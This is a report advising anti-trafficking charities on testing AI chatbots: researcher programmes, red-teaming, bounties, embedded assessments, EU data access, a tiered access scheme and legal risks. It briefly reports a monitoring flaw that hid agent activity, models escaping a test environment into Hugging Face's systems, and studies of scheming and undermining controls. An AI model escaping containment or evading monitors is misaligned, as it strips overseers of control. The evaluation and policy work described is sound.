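Most small charities should begin with the public product. Victims and traffickers use it, and charities can publish their findings without anyone's approval. The other routes are worth the trouble when charities have a question they can't answer with an ordinary account, or want to influence a product before release.

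### Ordinary accounts and research credits

The main risk of testing as an ordinary user is a ban. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. In that time, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, so they don't show how often it bans good-faith testers. But a charity shouldn't count on getting an account back, so it should save every result outside the account as it goes.

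A researcher-access programme sounds like the solution to this problem. In practice, the programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic provide money rather than permission.

According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants can receive up to $1,000 in credits for the company's API, which lets software send requests to a model. Non-profits qualify if they do research, but not if they want help with their operations. OpenAI reviews applications in March, June, September and December, and successful applicants can expect their credits four to six weeks after the review ends. A charity that just misses one review could therefore wait more than four months. The subject would fit, because OpenAI includes misuse, red teaming and AI's effects on different groups among the areas it wants to support. OpenAI asks applicants to read its sharing and publication policy before applying.

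Anthropic's programme is a worse match. According to *What is the External Researcher Access Program?*, the company gives credits, normally $1,000, only for research on AI safety and alignment topics that it considers high priority. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. Anthropic reviews applications on the first Monday of each month, sometimes receives thousands in a week, and doesn't reply to applicants it turns down.

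Anthropic and OpenAI both apply their usage policies to the researchers they support. Anthropic warns that it will act whenever an organisation's requests reach its threshold for violations. It can exempt red teamers who already work closely with one of its employees, if the employee asks for internal approval. A charity is unlikely to have such a contact, so the exemption mostly helps people with industry connections. If a researcher loses access to OpenAI's systems, they have to appeal to get it back.

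Anthropic's credits are only a modest advantage, because a few hundred short conversations would probably cost much less than $1,000. The credits also don't work in the Claude app, where most members of the public would use the model. The app may add instructions and filters that API users don't get, so if the charity finds a failure through the API, it should repeat some of the tests in the app before telling anyone that ordinary users are at risk.

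OpenAI has a much larger scheme for academics, but a charity can't easily use it. In July 2026 the company offered 100,000 researchers free use of its advanced models through 2027 for work in science and mathematics, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). Each researcher may invite four collaborators, but only from their own institution, so a professor couldn't add the charity's caseworkers.

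### Paid experts and the fields they come from

A paid expert can influence a product before its public release. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red teamers who together spoke 45 languages, according to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They had access to successive versions of the model for several months. A survivor who noticed a dangerous answer at that stage might get it corrected before anyone relied on it.

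In 2023 OpenAI invited experts to join a standing Red Teaming Network. It promised to pay members for each project and said that as little as five hours a year would be useful. OpenAI chooses which members to call on. The work comes with a non-disclosure agreement that may last indefinitely, but members can still publish their other research. Applications closed on 1 December 2023, though the company said it might reopen them.

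The contract terms deserve a lawyer's attention. In 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that assess models before release. One excerpt requires the assessor to get written approval before publishing anything from the work, and treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and several assessors have published theirs after such a review. It also pledges never to make payment depend on the results. Even so, by accepting such terms, a charity whose work includes criticising companies would give one of them a veto over some of its findings.

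Another excerpt is more favourable. It exempts from confidentiality any non-commercial research on the public version of an OpenAI product, and anything discovered independently by staff without access to the confidential material. A charity could ask for the same wording. It could then let one person do the paid work while others test the public product, and keep dated records to show that the two were separate.

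A developer may not want a trafficking specialist. OpenAI's 2023 call listed 26 fields of interest, including child safety, law, psychology and persuasion, but not trafficking. It also welcomed "lived experiences", which a survivor could reasonably take as an invitation. OpenAI (2025) described the network as including civil society organisations that help identify "societal harms". The independent evaluations it described later that year mostly covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI systems that improve themselves, and scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. OpenAI also consults physicians and a council of experts on users' well-being.

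Anthropic's work with the non-profit Thorn comes closest to drawing on trafficking expertise. Anthropic asked Thorn's child-safety specialists about the signs of grooming, then used their advice to update its filters and usage policy, train its models and design later tests. Grooming overlaps with the recruitment of children for sex trafficking, but someone who understands grooming won't necessarily know how a labour trafficker controls an adult. Anthropic also says its internal and external red teams look for misuse such as fraud and incitement to violence.

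None of these programmes lists trafficking or survivor expertise among the fields it draws testers from. Individual testers may have such experience, but confidentiality agreements could keep the public from knowing.

The companies' own safety plans help explain the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' policies for managing catastrophic risks. The policies focus on risk categories chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified. Trafficking harms people one at a time and doesn't fit a plan for catastrophes, so a charity will probably have more success with the staff who write usage policies and handle child safety than with those who run catastrophic-risk tests.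 Thorn's work with Anthropic suggests that such staff listen to outside specialists.

### Events and bounties

At a public red-teaming event, such as the one at DEF CON in 2023, the organiser arranges access to the models and usually sets the tasks. Visitors' turns are usually too short to test a conversation in which a woman gradually reveals that her employer has her passport, and a crowded hall is a poor place for a survivor to think about such experiences. Events are better for recruiting volunteers and showing journalists the problem. A charity could hold its own event and choose the scenarios, but it would still need accounts or a developer willing to provide access.

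OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for reports of safety problems in March 2026, but the rules would probably exclude the hotel advert. OpenAI won't pay for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards, and gives the example of jailbreaks that produce information easily found with a search engine. Fake job adverts are easy to find. OpenAI may make exceptions for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy, and a charity could argue that its finding qualifies.

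The bounty does cover AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing websites or filling in forms. OpenAI accepts reports of an agent doing something potentially harmful if the harm is plausible and material. A charity's report might therefore qualify if it showed that an agent would post adverts in a victim's name on several sites, or search for a person who had escaped. The charity should run such a test only with invented people and on websites it controls.

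OpenAI also runs occasional private bounties for particular kinds of harm, and the examples it gives concern biological risks. Anthropic has a separate bounty for jailbreaking. Researchers have to apply to take part in these bounties. If a charity wins a reward, the money should go to the organisation, which should still pay its testers by the hour.

### Models anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. A charity can test one of these open-weight models without an account that a company could suspend. If the charity runs the model on its own computer, the developer never sees the prompts, which gives survivors more privacy. But the charity needs someone who can install and run the model, and the largest models require expensive hardware or rented computers.

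Testing a model in its published state is much easier than finding out how dangerous someone could make it. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to estimate the most harm a malicious person could do with it in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations apart from the major AI companies have the necessary equipment and skills. The assessors' comments still led OpenAI to change its method.

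A charity may not learn much from testing open-weight models on the exploiter's side of the test plan. A trafficker who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies already in circulation, so a report that the model refused to write the advert would offer little reassurance. Testing the victim's side is more promising. Companies and charities can build advice services on these models, and a test could show whether such a service recognises that a user is under someone else's control. A charity thinking of building one should run the test first. The result won't show how ChatGPT or Claude would respond, because their models and safeguards are different. The legal limit on producing CSAM also applies to downloaded image generators.

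### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside a developer, usually in its offices, with roughly the access of an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out how this could work and reviews the first attempts. Assessors test internal systems, question the staff who run them, and read records such as incident reports. They can then compare these sources, for example to check whether employees follow a written policy.

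In March 2026 one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally. METR found that changing a single setting could hide an agent's activity from the monitors, a flaw that an outsider with a chatbot account could not have found. METR judged the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure.

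That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Their access was more limited than the word "embedded" suggests. They could not question the model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report except an agreed description of the work's scope and terms.

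In September the chief executives of both companies promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as its assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

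OpenAI's pilot seems to fall short of its promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that it appeared much more restrictive than employee-level access. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to run the pilot voluntarily.

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessors to publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings it merely disliked, and the assessors would disclose whether the deletions affected their conclusions. The paper also discusses exit clauses, which would let a developer stop publication of the findings. These clauses might persuade more companies to take part, but the public could then learn little more than that a review had happened.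 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work. A charity should ask for that right in any agreement with a developer, even if its access is modest.

#### Could an advocacy group take part?

The model that Charnock and colleagues propose does not expressly exclude advocacy groups, but its initial scope gives them little to do. The paper recommends starting with how developers monitor their internal AI agents, what they permit those agents to do, and whether the models are aligned. Survivors have no special knowledge of these subjects. The paper does call for assessments to expand into other areas, with several organisations contributing expertise where necessary, and leaves decisions about team membership to later work.

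Most charities would not meet current expectations for embedded assessors. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking that each embedded organisation have "deep relevant technical expertise". Anthropic requires expertise in assessing the capabilities of advanced models. It also requires financial independence, which could disqualify a charity that relies on a developer's donations. Embedded assessors may have to accept background checks, supervised equipment and limits on whom they can work for afterwards. A charity with five employees could hardly spare one for months on those terms.

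An advocacy group could still take part as an adviser. The letter's signatories want embedded evaluators to examine significant incidents of real-world harm, and ask companies to include different viewpoints and kinds of expertise. A technical organisation could lead the work while a caseworker and a survivor helped decide what to look for. They might ask whether the developer's filters catch deceptive recruitment, what happens when a victim reports a harmful answer, and whether anyone at the company has ever tested for trafficking.

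Some of these questions can be answered without anyone working in the company's offices. METR sent Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a detailed questionnaire about their models, internal use of AI and monitoring, and the companies' answers included unpublished information. An evaluator with that standing could add a page of questions from an anti-trafficking charity. The charity would be relying on the company's own account, but it could compare that account with its black-box results.

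The best evidence of how traffickers use a chatbot would be harder to obtain, because it is in users' private conversations. The open letter accepts that companies may withhold customers' sensitive data even from embedded evaluators. Some of those customers will be victims, who have more reason than most to want privacy. A developer could instead report how many recruitment messages its filters flagged and what its staff did about them. The letter also urges companies to give independent researchers broader access from outside, which would probably help a small charity sooner than embedding an evaluator with the developer.

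## Deciding who may test without leaving the choice to developers

A developer that admits outside testers usually decides who gets access, what they may test, and whether to suspend them, and often they need its approval to publish. Any one of these powers is enough to stop an unwelcome finding. The developer could admit a charity and then rule trafficking out of scope, close its account in the second week, or refuse to let it publish. A scheme that only changes who admits testers may therefore achieve very little.

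Different bodies could control different parts of the testing process. An independent panel could admit testers, and published rules could set the scope. The power to suspend testing is harder to take away from developers, because they can see an attack as it happens and need to be able to stop it, but someone else can decide whether the suspension was fair. Testers don't need approval to publish if they agree in advance to withhold certain details, such as the wording of a prompt that defeats a safeguard.

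Developers have tended to judge these disputes themselves. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that Meta and Anthropic both reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a tester was acting in good faith. Of the seven companies they compared, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney seemed to let users appeal enforcement of their usage policies. Anthropic now handles appeals too, but a tester's appeal still goes to the company that made the original decision.

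### Five ways to choose testers

The simplest option is to let anyone who follows published rules of conduct test, and to review what they did only if somebody complains. The rules might require testers to use invented people and keep dated notes. Longpre and colleagues take this idea from an earlier proposal about social media research, which would protect researchers based on their conduct rather than their identity. Nobody needs permission, so there is no refusal to appeal. But a charity would learn only afterwards whether its conduct was good enough, and a group that can't afford a lawyer may decide not to risk it. A trafficker could also test under these rules, but he would gain only an excuse to offer if the developer caught him. The main protection testers need is a right to appeal against a finding of bad faith, which someone other than the developer should hear.

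Registration gives the charity more certainty. Before starting, it would file a short notice of who it is, which accounts it will use and what it will test. The registrar would check that the notice was complete but could not reject it because the subject was awkward. If the developer later closed an account, the charity could prove that it had described the test beforehand. Some survivors would not take part if they had to put their names on a list, so the charity should be able to register on their behalf. A trafficker might register a sham charity in the hope that developers would be slower to ban him. The registrar should therefore confirm that the organisation exists, and the notice should protect only the accounts and subject it names. Anyone the registrar rejects or strikes off should be able to appeal.

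A developer that used the register to identify testers' accounts could make its chatbot more careful with them, and the charity's published results would then not show how the chatbot treats ordinary users. The registrar should keep the register confidential and confirm that an account belongs to a tester only after the developer has suspended it.

An independent body could vet each project in advance when testers need access that ordinary users don't have, such as a model with reduced safeguards. Vetting keeps out people who lack the time or the paperwork, even if their question is good. To get access, a bad actor would need either a convincing project and false credentials or an accomplice on an approved team. Rejected applicants can appeal effectively only if the body has to explain its decisions and different people hear the appeal.

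Under accreditation, an organisation qualifies once and can then run many tests. Regular testers avoid repeated applications, but the insurance, written policies and security certificates needed to qualify cost a charity with five employees nearly as much as they cost a large institute. A trafficker could most easily gain access by taking a job with an accredited organisation, whose good name would make people less suspicious of him. Appeals would go to the accrediting body, and if established testers control it, they may have an interest in keeping newcomers out.

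Lotteries and reserved places help when there are more suitable applicants than places. A lottery can't establish that anyone is trustworthy, so it should include only people who have passed whatever check the access requires. It then stops well-connected applicants from getting priority. A bad actor could improve their chances by entering under several names. Applicants can't sensibly appeal against bad luck, but they can challenge a badly run draw or a decision that they were ineligible.

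If most applicants came from universities, a lottery would tend to give universities most of the places. Reserving places for small or survivor-led groups would correct that imbalance. The difficulty is deciding which groups are survivor-led. Organisers should ask who controls the group's decisions and budget, without asking anyone to prove what happened to them. They should also reserve some of the places for survivors of labour trafficking.

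### Letting other institutions approve accounts

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of safe harbor: a promise not to sue good-faith testers, and a "technical safe harbor" that would protect testers' accounts. They proposed the second because a promise not to sue is little help to someone who can no longer log in. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. One was an artist investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied other people's work. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning, and the lost subscriptions could soon add up to hundreds of dollars. In a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, some of Longpre's group extended the idea to other technical obstacles, such as limits on how many requests an account can send.

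In one of the two versions of the technical safe harbor, developers delegate approval to universities, government bodies or civil society organisations. Each partner receives its own keys to the developer's API, decides who in its network may use them, and takes responsibility for any misuse, which the developer can trace back to that partner. The University of Michigan had already acted as the intermediary for independent research on Meta's user data. Longpre and colleagues suggested starting with the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that shares computing resources with researchers. The programme would help choose the partners, including non-profits such as EleutherAI and MLCommons.

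The other version is for companies that won't share control over approval. They would publish their selection criteria, answer every applicant within a set time and give reasons. Researchers could appeal a suspension, ideally to independent reviewers, and the company would restore their accounts if they had worked in good faith. Outsiders could then see whether a company kept rejecting its critics. But the charity would get help only after losing its account, and it might already have promised a survivor that testing would end by a certain date.

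Universities might simply replace developers as gatekeepers. A university that is responsible for misuse has a reason to turn away anyone who might embarrass it, and a small charity that wants to test whether a chatbot will write traffickers' adverts would look riskier than a professor. The charity might need an academic to vouch for it, much as it might now need a friend at the company. If the developer cancelled the university's keys because of one person's mistake, everyone else who used them would lose access too. Longpre and colleagues themselves warned of "severe limitations" if developers picked only a few partners or left out the more critical organisations.

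Letting partners such as universities decide who may test could still be worthwhile, because a university doesn't lose customers when a chatbot fails a test. It would help most if someone other than the developers chose the partners, at least one partner worked with survivors, and applicants rejected by one partner could try another. If a tester breaks the rules, only that person should lose access, provided the partner carried out the agreed checks. The charity should also repeat some of its tests from ordinary accounts, because special access keys show the developer which requests come from researchers.

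### What happened when the EU took the decision away from companies

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms and search engines, provides the best evidence of how independent vetting works. Article 40 gives researchers access to data from services with more than 45 million users in the EU so they can study "systemic risks" such as illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors. The right covers access to data rather than testing, but the EU had to solve the same problem of deciding whom to trust.

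Article 40 will soon apply to a chatbot. The European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI's new duties begin in January 2027. They think it is unsettled how far those duties will extend beyond ChatGPT's search function to ordinary chat, where most people would ask for a job advert. Researchers can't use Article 40 for services that the Commission has not designated, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its guidance.

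#### Internal data and vetted researchers

To see a company's internal data, a person must become a vetted researcher. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* sets out seven conditions. Applicants must:

- belong to a research organisation
- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose their funding
- show that they can keep the data secure and confidential
- ask only for data that the project needs
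- study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them
- commit to publishing their results free of charge

Coimisiún na Meán is Ireland's media regulator and its Digital Services Coordinator, the national authority that handles these applications. Applicants can start with the coordinator in their own country, but the coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. For most large platforms, that country is Ireland.

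Non-profits can qualify. The EU's definition of a research organisation extends beyond universities, and the DSA's preamble allows for civil society organisations that do scientific research to support a public-interest mission. A charity that mostly provides housing and casework would probably need a research partner.

Article 40 takes much of the control away from companies. The coordinator approves the researcher and requests the data on their behalf. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling (2026) explain in *Open Sesame?* that the company can't simply refuse, though it can ask for changes if it proposes an alternative. Under the European Commission's detailed rules, the company may suggest how to provide the data, but the coordinator doesn't have to follow the suggestion.

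This was an improvement on paper, but the first applicants struggled. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's application in *If at first you don't succeed*. The team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, applied on the day the process opened in October 2025. They wanted TikTok data to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of them had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of the seven conditions. They had not even proved that they were researchers, because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages.

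Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves and think that such sensitive data deserves strict safeguards. They treated the application like a bid for a research grant, but it was a legal procedure that needed their universities' lawyers, data protection officers and security staff from the start. Most charities have no such staff. Applicants also face what Klinger and colleagues call a Catch-22, because they need to secure funding before they apply, while funders often want to know that the data will be available before they pay.

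Other applicants had little more success. The European Commission counted 49 applications by 19 May 2026 in *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The next day, Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that nobody had yet obtained access. In September, Bruns (2026) summarised a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. According to that summary, the coordinators were "a major gatekeeper" and had still not approved any applications for internal data.

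Vermeulen and Lemoine gave a conflicting account earlier that month, writing that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated systems, was already using vetted access to study Google's AI-generated search summaries. But AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes only an application, made in the first week of the new process after a 20-month wait for the rules. Given Weller's talk, AlgorithmWatch had probably applied but not yet received any data.

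#### Public data and non-profits

A separate rule, Article 40(12), covers data that anyone can see on a service. *Researchers’ access to data*, by Romania's communications regulator ANCOM, explains that researchers at non-profit organisations can use this rule. They must meet the conditions on commercial independence, funding, security and necessity, but don't have to belong to a research organisation. The charity could therefore apply in its own name.

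It would apply to the company, however, because platforms vet these applicants themselves, as Klinger and colleagues note. TikTok accepted 34% of applications in the second half of 2024 and 76% in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's rate rose from 33% to 61%. Researchers who reported their experiences to a tracking project waited an average of 69 days for X, 32 for TikTok and 13 for YouTube, though these averages are based on only 33 cases. X was also the strictest, rejecting about three-quarters of applications according to tracking data cited on Bruns's Snurblog.

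The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, and Verfassungsblog (2025) lists access to public data as one of the three grounds. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, the decision established that platforms can't reject researchers for their affiliation or location, charge prices that restrict research, or use their terms to ban scraping (automatically collecting data from web pages). In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out (Executive Digest, *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência*, 2026). Researchers had waited years for that result, but at least a regulator could overrule the company.

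The charity may gain little from this rule even after January. People's conversations with ChatGPT are private, and it is unclear whether an answer to the charity's own prompt counts as publicly accessible data. Platforms will probably resist broad readings of that phrase, according to Verfassungsblog.

Companies admitted many researchers within weeks, while the independent coordinators apparently admitted none in almost a year. The comparison is a little unfair because the coordinators' process was new and covered internal data, which is more sensitive. Still, an independent gatekeeper can exclude a charity as effectively as a hostile company can if it demands paperwork that only an organization with a university's resources could manage. Anyone designing a scheme for AI testing should budget for staff to help applicants and let them correct a missing translation before rejecting them.

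### Whether testing needs a gate at all

There is a strong case for letting anyone test the public version of a chatbot. Traffickers don't apply for permission, so a charity that has to wait for it is at a disadvantage in finding the flaws they use. Longpre and colleagues make the same argument about account bans, which discourage honest researchers from investigating what malicious users exploit. A tester with an ordinary account also receives nothing that other customers don't.

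Some gatekeeping would remain even there. After a complaint, someone has to judge whether the tester acted in good faith, and developers decide who can have an account. Longpre and colleagues point out that this gives developers more control than search engines, which people can use without an account, or social media companies, whose posts are often public.

Deeper access, however, requires some selection of testers. If a trafficker obtained users' private conversations, no later investigation could make them private again. A tester given a model without safeguards could also do harm with it before anyone reviewed their work. And because staff can supervise only so many projects, a scheme with no selection would soon have a queue, which the best-connected groups would find ways to jump. The realistic aim is to have someone other than the developer select the testers, give reasons for each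 decision and answer to an appeal.

### A scheme in four tiers

A workable scheme would increase the scrutiny as the access becomes more dangerous. The time limits below are suggestions.

| Access | Check beforehand | Who admits testers | Suspension and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public product, ordinary account | None, but conduct rules apply | Nobody | The developer may suspend an account; an independent panel hears appeals |
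| 2. Public product, several accounts or automated requests | Registration of the organisation, accounts, dates and subject | A registrar, who must accept a complete form from a genuine organisation | The developer restores a registered account within five working days or sends the panel evidence of misuse |
| 3. Reduced safeguards, unreleased models or unpublished statistics | Vetting of the project, the people and their security | The panel, within 20 working days | The developer may pause access for five working days; the panel decides what happens next |
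| 4. Users' conversations or other personal data | The same vetting, plus proof that less sensitive data would not do | The panel, with a data protection specialist | The panel may end access at once; separate reviewers hear appeals |

The panel could include survivors, caseworkers, a security specialist and a lawyer, but nobody who works for a developer. Developers could pay for it through a common fund, so that no developer could withdraw its money after losing a case. The panel should publish how many applications it accepts from universities, companies and charities, which would show whether small groups were at a disadvantage. It could provide a secure computer system for groups that don't have one.

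The developer cannot veto publication under any tier. It could ask the panel to remove personal data or instructions for defeating a safeguard, but not criticism. Tests that might produce CSAM stay outside the scheme, because only the state can authorise them.

Developers could adopt the first two tiers voluntarily, but they would have more reason to resist the others, which a law would probably have to require. The main risk in tier 2 is that a trafficker who registers might keep his accounts for longer. The developer should therefore keep its ordinary filters on, and the registrar should check a sample of the conversations.

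#### One charity's application

Suppose the charity starts with one account and 20 pairs of requests, each with an exploiter's version and a victim's version. This is tier 1 testing, so the charity fills in no forms. The chatbot refuses to write most of the deceptive adverts in English but writes several in Romanian. To find out whether the pattern holds, the charity plans to run all 40 requests five times in each of eight languages, for a total of 1,600 conversations across four accounts.

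That puts it in tier 2. Its form names the charity and a research lead, lists the accounts and dates, and states the subject as deceptive recruitment and victims' requests for help. The charity promises to use only fictional people and employers and to request no images. The survivors who wrote the scenarios don't appear on the form. The registrar looks up the charity's registration, telephones the research lead and issues a receipt two days later.

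In the second week, the developer suspends two accounts for promoting fraud. The charity sends the panel its receipt, and the registrar confirms that the accounts are on the list. In response, the developer submits a conversation in which a tester typed the name of a real hotel. The panel decides that using the real name was a mistake, orders the developer to restore the accounts and tells the charity to delete the advert. The panel would have decided differently if the advert had contained a working phone number for applicants, which a trafficker would need but a tester would not.

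The charity now wants to know how often the developer's filters catch deceptive recruitment in real use, and applies under tier 4 to read flagged conversations. The panel refuses because monthly counts by language would be enough, and invites the charity to apply for those under tier 3. The charity has no security officer, so it agrees to use the panel's computer system.

The developer's engineers can prepare data for only three projects that quarter. One place is reserved for small organisations, and two qualify, so the panel holds a draw, which the charity loses. The charity can challenge how the panel ran the draw but not the result, and it keeps its approval for the next quarter without reapplying.

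Meanwhile the panel finishes its report on the eight languages and sends the developer an advance copy. The developer asks it to remove three prompts and a paragraph about how long the company took to reply to the charity's emails. The panel removes the prompts because they would help a trafficker, but it keeps the paragraph.

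## Protecting testers from lawsuits and account bans

The charity in the last example got its accounts back because an independent panel could order the developer to restore them. No such panel exists yet. A charity that tests a chatbot today has to rely on the developer's terms of use, any promises the developer has made, and laws written to address hacking and piracy. Asking a chatbot for a false job advert is generally lawful if nobody posts the result, so the charity has more reason to worry about bans and lawsuits than about prosecution. Producing some images, however, is a crime.

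### What a developer could do

Testers are far more likely to be banned than sued, because a developer can close an account without going to court. The generative AI examples that Longpre and colleagues gave in 2024 were mostly suspended accounts, while most of their examples of legal threats came from computer security and social media. A banned tester may be unable to open a new account, because some companies also block the person's credit card and email address. The charity should keep its testing accounts separate from any that its office depends on, although a developer may still link them.

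Suing to recover an account is unlikely to work. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, rejected a Canadian news site's claim that Meta had broken their agreement by cancelling its Facebook account. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban*, the court decided that Meta had acted as a publisher, so it was protected by Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from many claims about other people's content. A court might decide differently about a chatbot account, which is not much like a news site's Facebook page, but the charity would have to pay lawyers to bring the case.

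#### Breach of the terms of service

To win damages for breach of contract, a developer would have to prove that the charity accepted the terms, broke one of them and caused a loss. It could probably prove the first two easily. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in their models, such as attempts to get round safeguards. Loss is much harder to prove, because a few hundred conversations cost a developer very little and the charity may have paid for them. The developer would therefore have to claim for business lost when customers left after reading the charity's report, and a US court has rejected a similar claim.

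A lawsuit over testing alone is therefore unlikely, but the wording of the terms can still frighten people. In 2023 Midjourney warned in its terms that if users knowingly infringed intellectual property and cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Longpre and colleagues thought this deterred research like that of the artist Midjourney suspended.

#### Computer misuse

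The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US computer-misuse law, prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. The government can prosecute violations, and the computer's owner can sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who was entitled to use a database had not broken this law by searching the database for an improper purpose. By the same reasoning, a charity that types forbidden requests into a chatbot through its own account has probably broken the developer's terms but not the CFAA. A private claim usually also requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

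The risk is greater if a tester borrows someone else's login or keeps using the system after the developer has told them to stop. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook sent it a written demand to stay out. If a developer bans the charity and sends a similar letter, the charity should talk to a lawyer before opening another account.

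In a more recent case, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. A lower court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in August 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reported that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the tool had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws. Crocker (2026), in *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF that Building a Web Browser Doesn’t Violate*, welcomed this as a commonsense technical reading of the CFAA. He works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had argued for that result. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), but the ruling concerned a temporary order,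 and Amazon could still win the case.

The decision offers little reassurance to a charity that uses an agent to run its tests. Mike Masnick explained on Techdirt's *9th circuit* page that the court treated a person, rather than the AI tool, as the one accessing the computer. If the agent accessed a system the charity had no right to enter, the charity couldn't blame the agent.

Criminal charges under the CFAA are unlikely. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy defines such research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", and a false job advert may not count as either. The policy also doesn't stop a company from suing, and a later administration could withdraw it. OpenAI has already alleged that The New York Times's research into its model amounted to hacking, in an attempt to have the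 newspaper's copyright infringement lawsuit against it dismissed.

#### Getting round technical protection

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Congress had in mind measures such as the encryption on DVDs, but a developer might argue that a chatbot's safeguards also qualify and that a jailbreak circumvents them. The argument seems weak where the jailbreak only produces a new job advert, because nobody has unlocked a copyrighted work. It would be stronger if a tester extracted a protected book or the developer's own code. Ordinary requests involve no circumvention, so the charity can reduce this small risk further by trying them first and using jailbreaks only where its test plan needs them.

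Criminal liability under section 1201 requires a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain, so a charity is unlikely to face it. Security researchers have an exemption from the section, and other researchers petitioned for a similar one to study bias in generative AI. The US Copyright Office recommended against the proposed exemption in October 2024, largely because the researchers' difficulties came from terms of service and account controls rather than section 1201.

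#### Defamation

After publication, the company could sue the charity for defamation, meaning a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In the United States the company would have to prove that the statement was false and that the charity was at least careless about the truth. In England the charity would have to prove that its statement was true. The best protection is a narrow claim with records to support it. "The chatbot wrote the advert in 31 of 40 attempts between 3 and 9 March" is easier to defend and less likely to prompt a lawsuit than "the company helps traffickers".

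A company may also be able to choose where to sue. X brought a defamation case in Ireland against Media Matters, an American watchdog, over an article about the platform. A judge in California ordered X to stop pursuing the Irish case, but the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order in December 2025. The court decided that Media Matters had waited too long before trying to bring the dispute to California (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). A charity that receives a claim from abroad should get advice immediately, even if the claim looks absurd. Charities should also check whether their insurance covers defamation and foreign lawsuits before they publish anything.

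### X's lawsuit against the Centre for Countering Digital Hate

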